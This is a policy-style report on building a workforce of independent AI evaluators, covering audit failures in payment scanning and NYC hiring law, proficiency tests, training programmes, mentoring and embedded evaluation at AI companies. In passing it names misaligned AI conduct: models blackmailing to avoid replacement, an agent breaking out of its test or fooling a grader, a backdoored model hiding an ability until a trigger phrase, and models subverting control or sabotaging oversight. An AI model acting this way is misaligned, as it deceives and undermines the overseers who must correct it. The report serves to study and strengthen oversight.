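All six eventually passed the shop with flaws still in it. Scanner 2 left seven of the detectable flaws in place, and the others left 15 or more. Scanners 1 and 4 used the same scanning system, though their prices differed sixfold. None of the approved scanners detected that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted, or that an attacker could feed commands to its database through the login page.

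Some of the failures were errors of judgement. All six scanners detected that the database was open to the internet, which is an automatic fail under the council's guidelines, but only two required the researchers to fix it. A test of AI evaluators should therefore grade their conclusions as well as their findings. For example, it should mark down an evaluator who finds that a monitoring system misses half of all attacks but describes the risk as low.

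The results don't show that approval is worthless. The approved scanners each found at least 16 flaws, while one unapproved scanner found only seven, and Rahaman and colleagues warn that six companies are too few for a comparison. They also scanned 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have kept them from passing. That evidence is weaker because they had to assume most of those shops had passed a scan.

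The study does not show why companies that had passed a practical exam did so badly on a similar one. One difference is that the companies knew they were being tested in the council's exam, whereas the researchers' shop looked like any other customer. Shops also choose and pay their own scanning company, and one that demands ten repairs is more attractive than one that demands 21. If that is the explanation, a harder entrance exam would not have helped much, but surprise checks afterwards might have.

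The comparison with frontier AI is limited because these were cheap automated scans that took a few hours. The researchers did not test the experts who visit large merchants in person, whose work is more like an AI audit.

### New York's auditors

New York City required audits without setting up any chain of accreditation for the auditors. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for race and sex bias, and publish the results. The law requires that auditors have no financial stake in the outcome but sets almost no requirements for their competence.

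*Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked under the law. The interviewees came from social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology, and disagreed about what an auditor was, including whether one could also advise the client. Some employers had their own staff do the audits, on the grounds that another department counted as independent. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

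*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of the published audits, by 11 auditors. To calculate the central measure, the impact ratio, an auditor divides the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. Calculated this way, the ratio can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to compare with. In some of the audits that used test data in place of real applicants, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, so the results contain no information about whether the real tool is biased.

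Missing data was a more common problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and a tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which is the usual threshold for suspecting discrimination. Suppose also that another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's selection rate falls to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67. If it selected all 20, the ratio rises to 1. A competent auditor would report that range. Gerchick and colleagues found missing race or sex data in 83% of the audits, and calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. The figure was 28% if the unknown applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the known ones. One auditor said tools had "passed" in audits that lacked these data for most applicants.

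An accreditor who checked a few files would probably have caught the random scores and the impossible ratios, but accreditation would not have fixed the law's larger weaknesses. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they may keep using a tool no matter how biased the audit finds it to be. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 that had posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective".

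Brown knows this market first-hand, since BABL AI produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. His complaint that clients can't recognise a competent auditor is plausible, since 11 auditors could not agree on a single division and frontier evaluators have far more room to differ.

### A proficiency test with planted flaws

One way to check the quality of evaluators' work is to have two of them do the same job and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest such agreement as one measure of audit quality. It works less well in a small field, where two evaluators who learned the same methods from the same people may agree and both be wrong. Testing evaluators on systems with planted flaws avoids this problem because the tester knows what they should find.

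Each case would look like ordinary work. It might be a batch of transcripts in which one agent broke out of its test, a hacking exercise left connected to the internet, or a grading script that an agent can fool. A harder case might be a small model trained to hide an ability until a certain phrase appears. Senior evaluators could be given a developer's risk argument in which two supposedly independent pieces of evidence would fail together.

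How many cases does a fair test need? Suppose an examiner wants to pass evaluators who find 80% of flaws and fail those who find 60%. The examiner accepts a 5% chance of passing the weaker evaluator and wants an 80% chance of passing the better one. With p₀ as the weaker rate and p₁ as the better one, the usual approximation is:

cases needed = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

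The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% and 80%. The formula gives (0.806 + 0.337) ÷ 0.2, or 5.71, which squares to 32.6, so the test needs 33 cases. An evaluator who finds 60% of flaws would reach the pass mark of 25 about 4% of the time, and one who finds 80% would reach it 80% of the time.

One in five of the better evaluators would therefore fail, which is harsh if their job depends on the result. If evaluators were allowed a second attempt with new cases, 96% of the better ones would pass, but so would about 9% of the weaker ones. Distinguishing between evaluators closer in ability would take far more cases.

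| Weaker evaluator finds | Better evaluator finds | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 13 |
| 60% | 80% | 33 |
| 80% | 90% | 83 |
| 70% | 80% | 119 |
| 90% | 95% | 184 |

A test of this kind can realistically screen out weak evaluators, but it can't rank strong ones. These figures all apply to judging one evaluator against a fixed standard. Comparing two evaluators on separate sets of cases would take about 64 cases each to distinguish a score of 80% from one of 60%.

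The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which can easily be wrong. In the flawed shop, seven of the 29 detectable flaws concerned encryption, and Scanner 3 missed all seven, so a single blind spot was counted as seven misses. If each case contained five flaws, and an evaluator's results on flaws in the same case had a correlation of 0.3, the test would need 33 × (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 73 flaws. Those would fit into 15 cases, so putting several flaws in each case could still save work.

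Some cases must contain no flaw, because otherwise an evaluator could get full marks by raising the alarm every time. Scanner 2, the best of the six, reported one flaw that wasn't there after misreading how the shop handled different currencies. Distinguishing an evaluator who raises false alarms on 10% of clean cases from one who does so on 30% takes another 26 cases, for a total of 59.

### What the cases would cost

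The researchers built the flawed shop cheaply by adapting free software and running it on one small rented server, and they paid $1,198 for all the scans. Their main expense must have been their own time.

Cases for frontier evaluators would need more of that time, and the people who could build them are scarce. If an experienced evaluator takes two weeks to build each case and a colleague takes another week to check it, the 59 cases would take 177 person-weeks and cost about $1.8 million at AVERI's budget per head. The three weeks are a guess. Clean cases may take the longest to check, because if the builders miss a real flaw, a candidate who finds it would lose marks for a correct answer.

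Sitting the test would also take a lot of time and money. At half a day per case, each candidate would need almost six working weeks, and twenty evaluators would need 118 person-weeks. Cases would have to be much smaller than real jobs to limit the cost of computing. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used about $300 worth of computing for every transcript their agents read, so a case with 100 such transcripts would cost about $30,000 per candidate.

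Testing a whole organisation would take less staff time than testing each person in it. An evaluation organisation could divide the 59 cases among its staff, much as it divides real work, and the test would take six person-weeks in total. That may be enough for a regulator that licenses organisations, although the result would not identify a weak individual on a strong team.

The cases would not last long either. Former candidates reveal what was in the exam, as the leak of notes on CREST's exams showed, and cases built around this year's models will be out of date in two years. Replacing a third of them every year would take about 60 person-weeks, or roughly $600,000.

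Hiding test cases in ordinary work would be the best guard against special preparation, and it is close to what Rahaman and colleagues did to the scanners. It is much harder with frontier AI because there are only a few developers. Evaluators would recognise a fake one, and a real one would have to help plant false evidence in its own audit. The oversight body would need a sealed record of the flaw in advance, and would have to step in after the evaluator reported it but before anyone warned the public about a danger that didn't exist. It would also need people to write the cases, and the few who could do it well would have to be tested on cases written by someone else.

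## Training new evaluators

Someone who trains to be an AI evaluator has to get into a programme, finish it, find a first job, and stay in evaluation when other employers offer more money. The field loses people at every stage. Programmes publish good figures on how many people apply and get in, but much less data on how many are still evaluating AI systems a few years later.

### From application to first job

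MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newer AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026. A language model screened out about a tenth of them. A language model also scored the rest against a set of rubrics, and those scores reduced the field to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. The mentors invited 519 to a work test or interview and ranked 189. The 126 people who got offers were 5.7% of applicants, compared with 33% in summer 2022, the first year of open applications, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

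Many of the people MATS rejects might have done just as well as those it accepts. When MATS (2026) compared past applications with mentors' later ratings, a commercial coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with how well they did. The whole application explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Range restriction must account for some of the weak correlations, because mentors rated only people who had been selected. The ratings are also crude, since a mentor who liked a fellow tended to give high marks for everything. Even so, MATS concluded that selecting people from applications is "fundamentally noisy" and recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. A programme that doubled its places would probably not have to accept much weaker people, although it would need more mentors.

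ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, received 571 applications for its course of May and June 2026. Of the 27 people who began, 26 finished. On the last day, six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were applying for jobs, two of them for opportunities that came from being at ARENA. Most people need longer than five weeks to find work, so a count on the last day is bound to be low. But eight of the 26 had come from AI safety jobs or fellowships, which suggests that ARENA partly improves the skills of people already in the field.

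AI companies also train people. Anthropic's researchers mentor outsiders in a four-month fellowship, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic. If 150 fellows have finished, Anthropic has recruited more than 50 of them, which is more than METR's whole staff. Anthropic has also helped fellows move into safety work elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many of them evaluate models independently.

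Universities have only just started training evaluators. In 2026, an academic programme in Valencia took 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants, as one of the fellows describes in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (Mason-Williams, 2026). Its founders wanted to relieve the shortage of evaluation experts at government institutes and research labs. They also planned to turn it into a full master's degree the following academic year, according to the announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluations*.

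UK AISI trains people partly through MATS. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* gives fellows access to AISI's computing resources and to frontier models before release, which few other beginners get. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but getting a job there after the fellowship can take longer if the post requires security vetting. Vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest clearance.

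| Route | Latest intake | Length | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 126 offers from 2,203 applicants | 12 weeks, often extended | 80% of pre-2025 alumni work in AI safety or security |
| ARENA | 26 finishers from 571 applicants | 5 weeks | 6 had jobs, all secured beforehand |
| Anthropic fellowship | More than 200 since early 2025 | 4 months | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic |
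| Valencia programme | 40 fellows from more than 600 applicants | 5 months | First cohort finished in 2026 |

Getting a first job in AI safety is a separate bottleneck. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. One organisation had received 670 applications for one post, yet jobs across the field stayed open for months. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Most of these jobs were in operations, policy or communications, so the figures may not apply to technical evaluators. Employers are probably cautious about hiring evaluators too, because a small evaluation team has few people to catch a bad hire's mistakes.

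Most fellowship alumni appear to stay in AI safety, but it is unclear how many become evaluators. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* finds the same share among more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but its author worked quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement about which jobs counted. AI safety covers far more than evaluation. MATS counts more than 200 alumni at a group of employers that includes METR and AISI, but also Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If all 126 people with offers for summer 2026 finish, 80% stay in AI safety, and one in ten of those becomes an evaluator, the cohort would produce about ten evaluators from 2,203 applicants. The one in ten is a guess, because no programme publishes the real share.

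### What trainees learn about evaluation

ARENA teaches evaluation for one week. Participants trace how an AI system could cause harm, write test questions with the help of a language model, build an AI agent, and learn to use Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. Their average self-rated confidence in the subject rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten, but beginners can be confident and wrong, like the student who misjudged every part of a security flaw. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and when a difference is statistically significant. Evaluators need to know this to judge whether a score is meaningful.

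The participants also thought they could have learned the evaluation week's material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results). This doesn't show that evaluation is easy, because ARENA probably teaches the parts that are easiest to put into exercises. Software tools are simpler to teach than judgement about whether a test measures what it is meant to.

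The Valencia programme covers that judgement in more depth. Its ten modules include experimental methods, red teaming, the regulation of AI, and "construct-based evaluation", which draws on how psychology measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. Fellows worked about 20 hours a week, did a small project in each module, and finished with an original study in teams. A graduate should know more methods than someone who has spent 12 weeks on one mentor's project, but may have had less practice with any of them.

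Mentored research is closer to an evaluator's job. In one project, Anthropic fellows put 16 frontier models in charge of email at simulated companies and found that models from several developers resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Fellows on such a project have to design a scenario, run it fairly across models and interpret the results. Shorter events involve some of the same work. At Arcadia Impact's *AI Evaluations*, a weekend-style research sprint in London, participants designed tasks for AISI's tests of unreleased models.

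Even a good technical programme doesn't teach everything an evaluation team needs. Kalkar and colleagues want teams that can also interview people, explain results to non-technical readers, and understand the settings where an AI system is used. They also want training programmes to teach professional ethics. They warn of a "monoculture", because evaluators and developers' staff already share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Training can make this worse. If Anthropic's researchers teach a fellow which dangers are worth studying, the fellow may later overlook the same dangers they do, even when working for another organisation.

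A 12-week fellowship is rarely enough to train someone to work alone. MATS reports that about 75% of its fellows continue into an extension of six to 12 months. In August it opened applications for a new residency, which gives researchers six months to two years to work on problems that include building evaluations. The fellowship and extension together take nine to 15 months, so someone starting now would have little or no time to spare before the first Illinois audits.

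### Why experienced mentors limit growth

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what was holding organisations back. They said that many talented beginners were entering the field but too few senior people could supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, and more funding doesn't raise that limit. Organisations therefore hire people who need almost no supervision, which keeps out the beginners who would have become the next supervisors.

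Money is a smaller obstacle. According to MATS, each fellow in its summer 2026 cohort received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing and meals. The stipends and computing come to about $3.2 million for 120 fellows, which would support seven people for a year at AVERI's rate.

MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026, which suggests that the problem isn't simply a shortage of people willing to mentor. Either MATS lacks room for them or it doesn't think most of them would be good at it. The interviewees wanted people with a sense of which research questions are worth asking, and a productive researcher may not be able to teach that. MATS also seems to be short of room, since it moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026 to expand its capacity (MATS).

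A simple model shows how mentoring limits growth. Let a be the share of evaluators who leave each year, m the share who mentor, k the number of trainees each mentor takes in a year, and c the share of trainees who become competent and stay. Each year the workforce multiplies by:

1 − a + mkc

A workforce of 100 evaluators with a = 0.15, m = 0.3, k = 2 and c = 0.5 loses 15 people during the year. Thirty mentors train 60 people, 30 of whom become competent and stay, so the year ends with 115 evaluators. If the workforce keeps growing by 15% a year, it doubles in about five years. All four inputs are illustrative, though two trainees per mentor a year is not far from the ratio at MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort.

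| Change to the starting case | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15% | 5.0 |
| Three trainees per mentor, equally well taught | 30% | 2.6 |
| 75% become competent and stay | 30% | 2.6 |
| 25% become competent and stay | 0% | Never |
| 20% of evaluators mentor | 5% | 14.2 |
| 25% of evaluators leave each year | 5% | 14.2 |

Because m, k and c multiply together, raising any one of them by a tenth adds three percentage points of growth. Cutting attrition by a tenth adds only 1.5. Of the three, c, the share of trainees who become competent and stay, is the easiest to raise. Giving each mentor a third trainee achieves nothing if the extra load reduces the share who succeed from a half to a third, and asking more evaluators to mentor takes time from evaluations. Raising c takes far less extra work, because mentors have already trained the people who then fail to find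 a job or leave for a developer. So c matters most in practice, but it is also the figure programmes know least about.

Mentoring also immediately reduces the amount of evaluation work the field can do. If each trainee takes up a fifth of a mentor's time, 60 trainees take up the time of 12 full-time evaluators. In the first year, the field would do the work of 88 people instead of 100. Organisations facing the Illinois audits in 2028 will be tempted to skip the training, and those that do will regret it around 2030.

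The model treats every evaluator as equally likely to be able to mentor, including those who finished training last month, so real growth would be slower at first. It also leaves out experienced hires from other employers, who would speed growth up. Without them, the tenfold expansion that METR's Neev Parikh would like to see takes more than 16 years in the starting case, and nearly nine if growth is 30% a year.

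Research managers could take some of the work off mentors. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the view of Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, that research managers are hard to find. They need some familiarity with the research, management experience and skill with people. A research manager can keep a project on schedule and notice when a trainee is stuck, leaving the senior evaluator to answer questions that only an expert can. Since many professions produce good managers, hiring them may be the easiest way to raise k without lowering c.

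### What public schemes in cybersecurity achieved

Governments have tried to train security specialists for decades, and their experience suggests that jobs for graduates matter as much as training places. The best-known American scheme is CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service, which the National Science Foundation has funded since the early 2000s. It pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree and provides a stipend. In return, graduates must work in government, usually federal, for as long as the scholarship lasted. Those who don't must repay the money as a loan.

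For most of the scheme's history, the great majority of graduates found qualifying posts. Then in January 2025 the federal government froze hiring, and it later cut staff at the agencies that usually hired these graduates. Some who had met the scheme's other requirements could not find a qualifying job and faced repaying tens of thousands of dollars. These decisions lowered c in the model, though they had nothing to do with the training.

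With a scholarship for AI evaluators, the risk that graduates can't find qualifying work would be even greater, because the field has so few employers. It would be safer to let graduates repay the scholarship by working at any IVO, nonprofit evaluator or state agency, and to pause the debt when none of them is hiring.

In 2014, Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to build a separate hiring system for cybersecurity staff, and the department opened it in November 2021. Candidates prove their skills in assessments and don't need a degree, and the department can pay them more than ordinary federal scales allow. This approach fits the evidence for work samples, but it took seven years to put into practice. If a state began building a similar system for its AI regulator now and took as long, it would finish in late 2033.

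NIST's *Why Employers Should Embrace Competency-Based Learning in Cybersecurity* recommends that all employers take the same approach, testing early how candidates work through a problem and providing more coaching inside the company. One of its three authors is the provost of a university that teaches this way, and the article gives no figures on how people hired using this approach perform.

Apprenticeship numbers can grow quickly. A 120-day American campaign in 2022 led to more than 7,000 cybersecurity apprentices, but only about 1,000 were in the private sector. Most of the rest were in the armed forces, where many were already serving. The number of apprentices is also a poor measure of how many became competent, so a scheme for evaluators should count the people still doing the work two years later.

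Competitions in which people race to break into practice systems give beginners useful experience, but it's unclear how much they help anyone get hired. Hamdan, Altindal and Chan-Tin, in *Important Factors in Obtaining a Job in Cybersecurity in the United States*, surveyed 26 people in 2025, seven of them hiring managers. Of those who answered the question about competitions, 57% called them helpful but unnecessary, and the rest called them essential. Every respondent's employer encouraged certifications, but none had encouraged competing. The sample is tiny and the answers are opinions about hiring, so the survey can't show whether competitors do better work. A competition in AI evaluation could at least have entrants do actual evaluation tasks. Arcadia Impact's sprint gave AISI a chance to see how strangers design tests, which an exam certificate wouldn't have shown.

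### Whether automation removes the practice

People have usually learned technical work by doing its simpler parts under supervision, and AI systems are now taking over those parts. Some of the teams at AI companies that MATS interviewed said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, because they could recognise badly designed code and correct it. Junior engineers often accepted code from the AI that somebody had to rewrite later. The organisations expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, and more who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems.

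American payroll records show that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly a fifth between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. AI may not be the main reason, since technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates had risen. Job advertisements for penetration testers have also fallen, and that decline too has several possible causes. But whatever started these declines, a company that can use an AI system for junior work has less reason to hire junior staff.

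Evaluation is vulnerable to this because evaluators learn so much of the skill by reading transcripts. Someone who has read several thousand knows what an agent's ordinary confusion looks like and will notice when the agent is doing something else. Claude's review of Anthropic's transcripts didn't take work from trainees, since nobody would have paid people to read them all. But it took staff who understood the tests to notice what an AI agent had missed in the first search. Newcomers who see only the few cases an AI system flags may never learn to suspect the rest.

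If an organisation stopped hiring juniors, the damage would take years to appear. At first it would get the same work done at lower cost, and its senior people would have more time for that work. It would run short of senior evaluators only when the present ones left, and by then the people who should have replaced them would be doing something else.

AI tools could also make training shorter, and ARENA's surveys provide weak evidence of this. Participants estimate how long they would have needed to learn each week's material alone. For the week on the internal workings of models, the average fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then to 2.4 over the last three courses. Better AI tutors could explain the fall, but so could the unusual number of doctoral students in the latest group, and both the estimates and the comparison across courses are guesswork. One participant thought the main benefit of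 the course was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", which an AI tutor doesn't supply just by being available at any hour.

Shorter training would make the workforce grow much faster. Suppose a mentor can supervise two people at a time. If training takes a year, the workforce in the starting case grows by 15% a year. If it takes six months, each mentor can train four people a year and growth rises to 45%. If it takes two years, each mentor trains one person a year and the workforce stops growing. But faster training helps this much only if trainees learn as much. If they finish in six months because an AI system did the difficult parts, and the share who become competent falls from 50% to 25%, growth drops back to 15%, even though the field trains twice as many people as it would with year-long training.

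AI tutors are likely to help most with material that has known answers, such as statistics and how to use evaluation software. MATS's interviewees thought the hardest skill to teach was research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. A trainee can now run ten experiments in the time one used to take, which should help if someone tells them which ones were not worth running.

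Organisations can also deliberately keep some evaluation work manual so that trainees get practice. A trainee could read a sample of transcripts and write down anything suspicious before seeing what the automated evaluator flagged, then discuss the differences with a mentor. This takes longer than letting the AI system do it, so an organisation would have to count the extra hours as training. Old proficiency tests would also be useful. Beginners can still learn from a case with a planted flaw after it has become too well known to test working evaluators. Because the answer is already on file, a mentor needs to step in only when the beginner can't see why they were wrong.

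## Borrowing experts from AI companies, consultancies and other professions

A borrowed researcher who already tests models at an AI company can be useful to an outside evaluator within weeks, while a newcomer first needs a fellowship of nine to 15 months. But the people who know the work best often have friends, shares or job prospects at the companies they would be assessing.

### People who leave AI companies

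Joe Benton and Josh Engels both left AI companies for METR in 2026. Benton came from Anthropic, where he had led research on sabotage evaluations, which test whether a model could secretly undermine the people overseeing it. METR therefore gained someone who had designed such tests and knew how an AI developer works from the inside.

People who still work for a rival developer would be just as skilled. In September, Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. They are probably right, because in November Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence to keep it from other developers. An AI company's experts generally have to resign before an outside evaluator can use them.

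Resigning from an AI company to join METR is expensive, because METR can't offer shares. But METR does have money to hire people. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, enough to employ twice its 35 staff for two years at AVERI's cost per person.

A new recruit may also have to sell shares. Anthropic's conditions for independent evaluators bar them from holding equity in the company they evaluate. Someone who kept Anthropic shares could still evaluate OpenAI under that rule, although a damning report on OpenAI might raise the value of those shares.

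People in AI safety disagree about whether METR's hiring takes experienced researchers away from other safety work. In a public exchange before Benton's move, Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its staff had previously held full-time technical jobs in AI safety. A critic recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed more than a dozen of them. Barnes replied that several had been students, or had worked in policy or grantmaking. She also named about 30 people with technical safety experience whom Anthropic had hired, far more than METR had.

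Barnes counted the technical safety jobs that people had given up, while her critic asked what those people would otherwise have done. The critic's question matters more to the rest of the field, but nobody can answer it with much confidence. In Benton's case, the loss to Anthropic's own safety work was real, because METR can report a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring but only Anthropic's staff can fix it.

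### Consultancies

A large consultancy can assign more people to evaluation in a month than METR has ever hired. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

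Faculty was an independent London company until Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026. It was known mainly for helping governments and businesses use AI, and had built a system that forecast demand for hospital beds during the pandemic. It also had some experience of AI safety from its work for AISI.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, enough at AVERI's rate to employ about 860 people, which is probably more than now work in the field outside the AI companies. But the two companies may not spend that much, and computing could take up a good part of what they do spend. Accenture would also have to train people to do the work or recruit them from the same small pool as everyone else.

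Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. She adds that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accenture and Anthropic also formed a joint business group in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Faculty's evaluators will therefore be testing a product that thousands of their colleagues help clients to install. If the evaluators found a serious danger in Claude, the news could cost both companies business.

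Choosing another big consultancy might not avoid the problem, because a regulator would find few large firms that earn nothing from frontier models. Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025)). PwC, one of the world's largest audit firms, uses Claude to build technology for its clients (Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026)). Bain has given Claude to its 19,000 employees and joined the top tier of Anthropic's partners, which requires 1,000 certified practitioners (Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026)).

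Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Taken literally, that rule would not cover Accenture's main conflict of interest, because Accenture sells its advice on Claude to businesses other than Anthropic. A better rule would also cover evaluators who make money from a developer's products.

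Consultancies know things that METR may not, such as how banks, hospitals and ministries use AI. Anthropic gives this as a reason for choosing Accenture. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. A consultancy that has dealt with the consequences of insecure software and inconsistent answers should be good at testing for them. It has less of an advantage in testing whether a model is hiding its abilities, because that rarely comes up in client work.

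### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Embedding evaluators in AI companies lets them examine things they could not see before, though it adds no new evaluators to the field. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, its non-public evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key staff. Reviewers who work this way can easily miss a problem they didn't know to ask about.

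In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm while only its developer is using it, and detecting that harm depends heavily on whether the company's monitors cover every use. Apollo had a commercial interest in the argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its reasoning applies equally to other evaluators.

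Six METR staff have had employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026, using equipment and desks the company provides. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

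Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives each of four organisations a defined task and the access that the organisation and OpenAI agree is needed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Notable condition |
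|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess the company's risks | Anthropic can redact but can't veto |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Apollo needs confirmation or its own proof to publish what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
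| Transluce | OpenAI | Check how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | The pilot lasts six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) commits six people for four months, or about 100 person-weeks, to study only one kind of misbehaviour. That is well above the 60 person-weeks assumed earlier for an audit of a whole company. If embedded work becomes standard, staffing needs will be closer to the bottom rows of the earlier staffing table than to the top.

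NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access still falls short of what Altman promised. An employee who notices something odd in another team's work can ask about it, but an assessor with a defined task may have to negotiate first. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes its choice of partners and notes that it acted voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like ordinary contract work.

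Apollo's rule on interviews may prove the most awkward. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because the engineer may be mistaken, but interviews are most valuable for things that nobody wrote down, and those are the hardest to establish by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

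### Specialists from other professions

Some of the knowledge an evaluation needs comes from fields outside AI. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics. In 2025 SecureBio and other researchers published a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, written with the help of dozens of virologists. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's best model at the time scored 44%.

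The virologists supplied the questions, the right answers and the human score for comparison, none of which a software engineer could have produced. Their low scores also suggest a limit to what one borrowed expert can do. If a model outperforms the virologist grading it, a surprising answer could be an error or something the virologist never learned. Evaluators then need several experts per question, or an experiment, to find out which.

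Penetration testers are easier to find, particularly now that employers are advertising fewer jobs for them. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' experiment earned up to $200 an hour. At that rate, paying three experts to spend a week each on every one of METR's 38 hardest tasks would cost about $900,000. Rates in other subjects can be much lower. Mercor, which finds specialists to write and grade tasks for AI developers, reported an average rate of about $85 an hour in 2025.

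Contractors like these can start within days, and they need little training if someone else designs the evaluation. A biologist with a university post also has less reason to please an AI company than an evaluator who hopes to work there. Someone who depends on a company like Mercor for regular work may be less independent, because AI developers are its main customers. A specialist who grades one set of answers also rarely sees the whole evaluation, so an employee of the evaluating organization still has to decide what the answers mean.

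### Crowds

AI companies and conference organisers sometimes invite large numbers of people to attack a model. In August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight companies' language models misbehave at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the IVO paper by Kalkar and colleagues, helped to organise it. Judges accepted 2,702 of about 17,500 conversations as successful attacks. Participants were especially good at getting models to agree with false sums. They worked in 50-minute sessions on challenges the organisers had set, so they had little chance of discovering a danger nobody had thought of.

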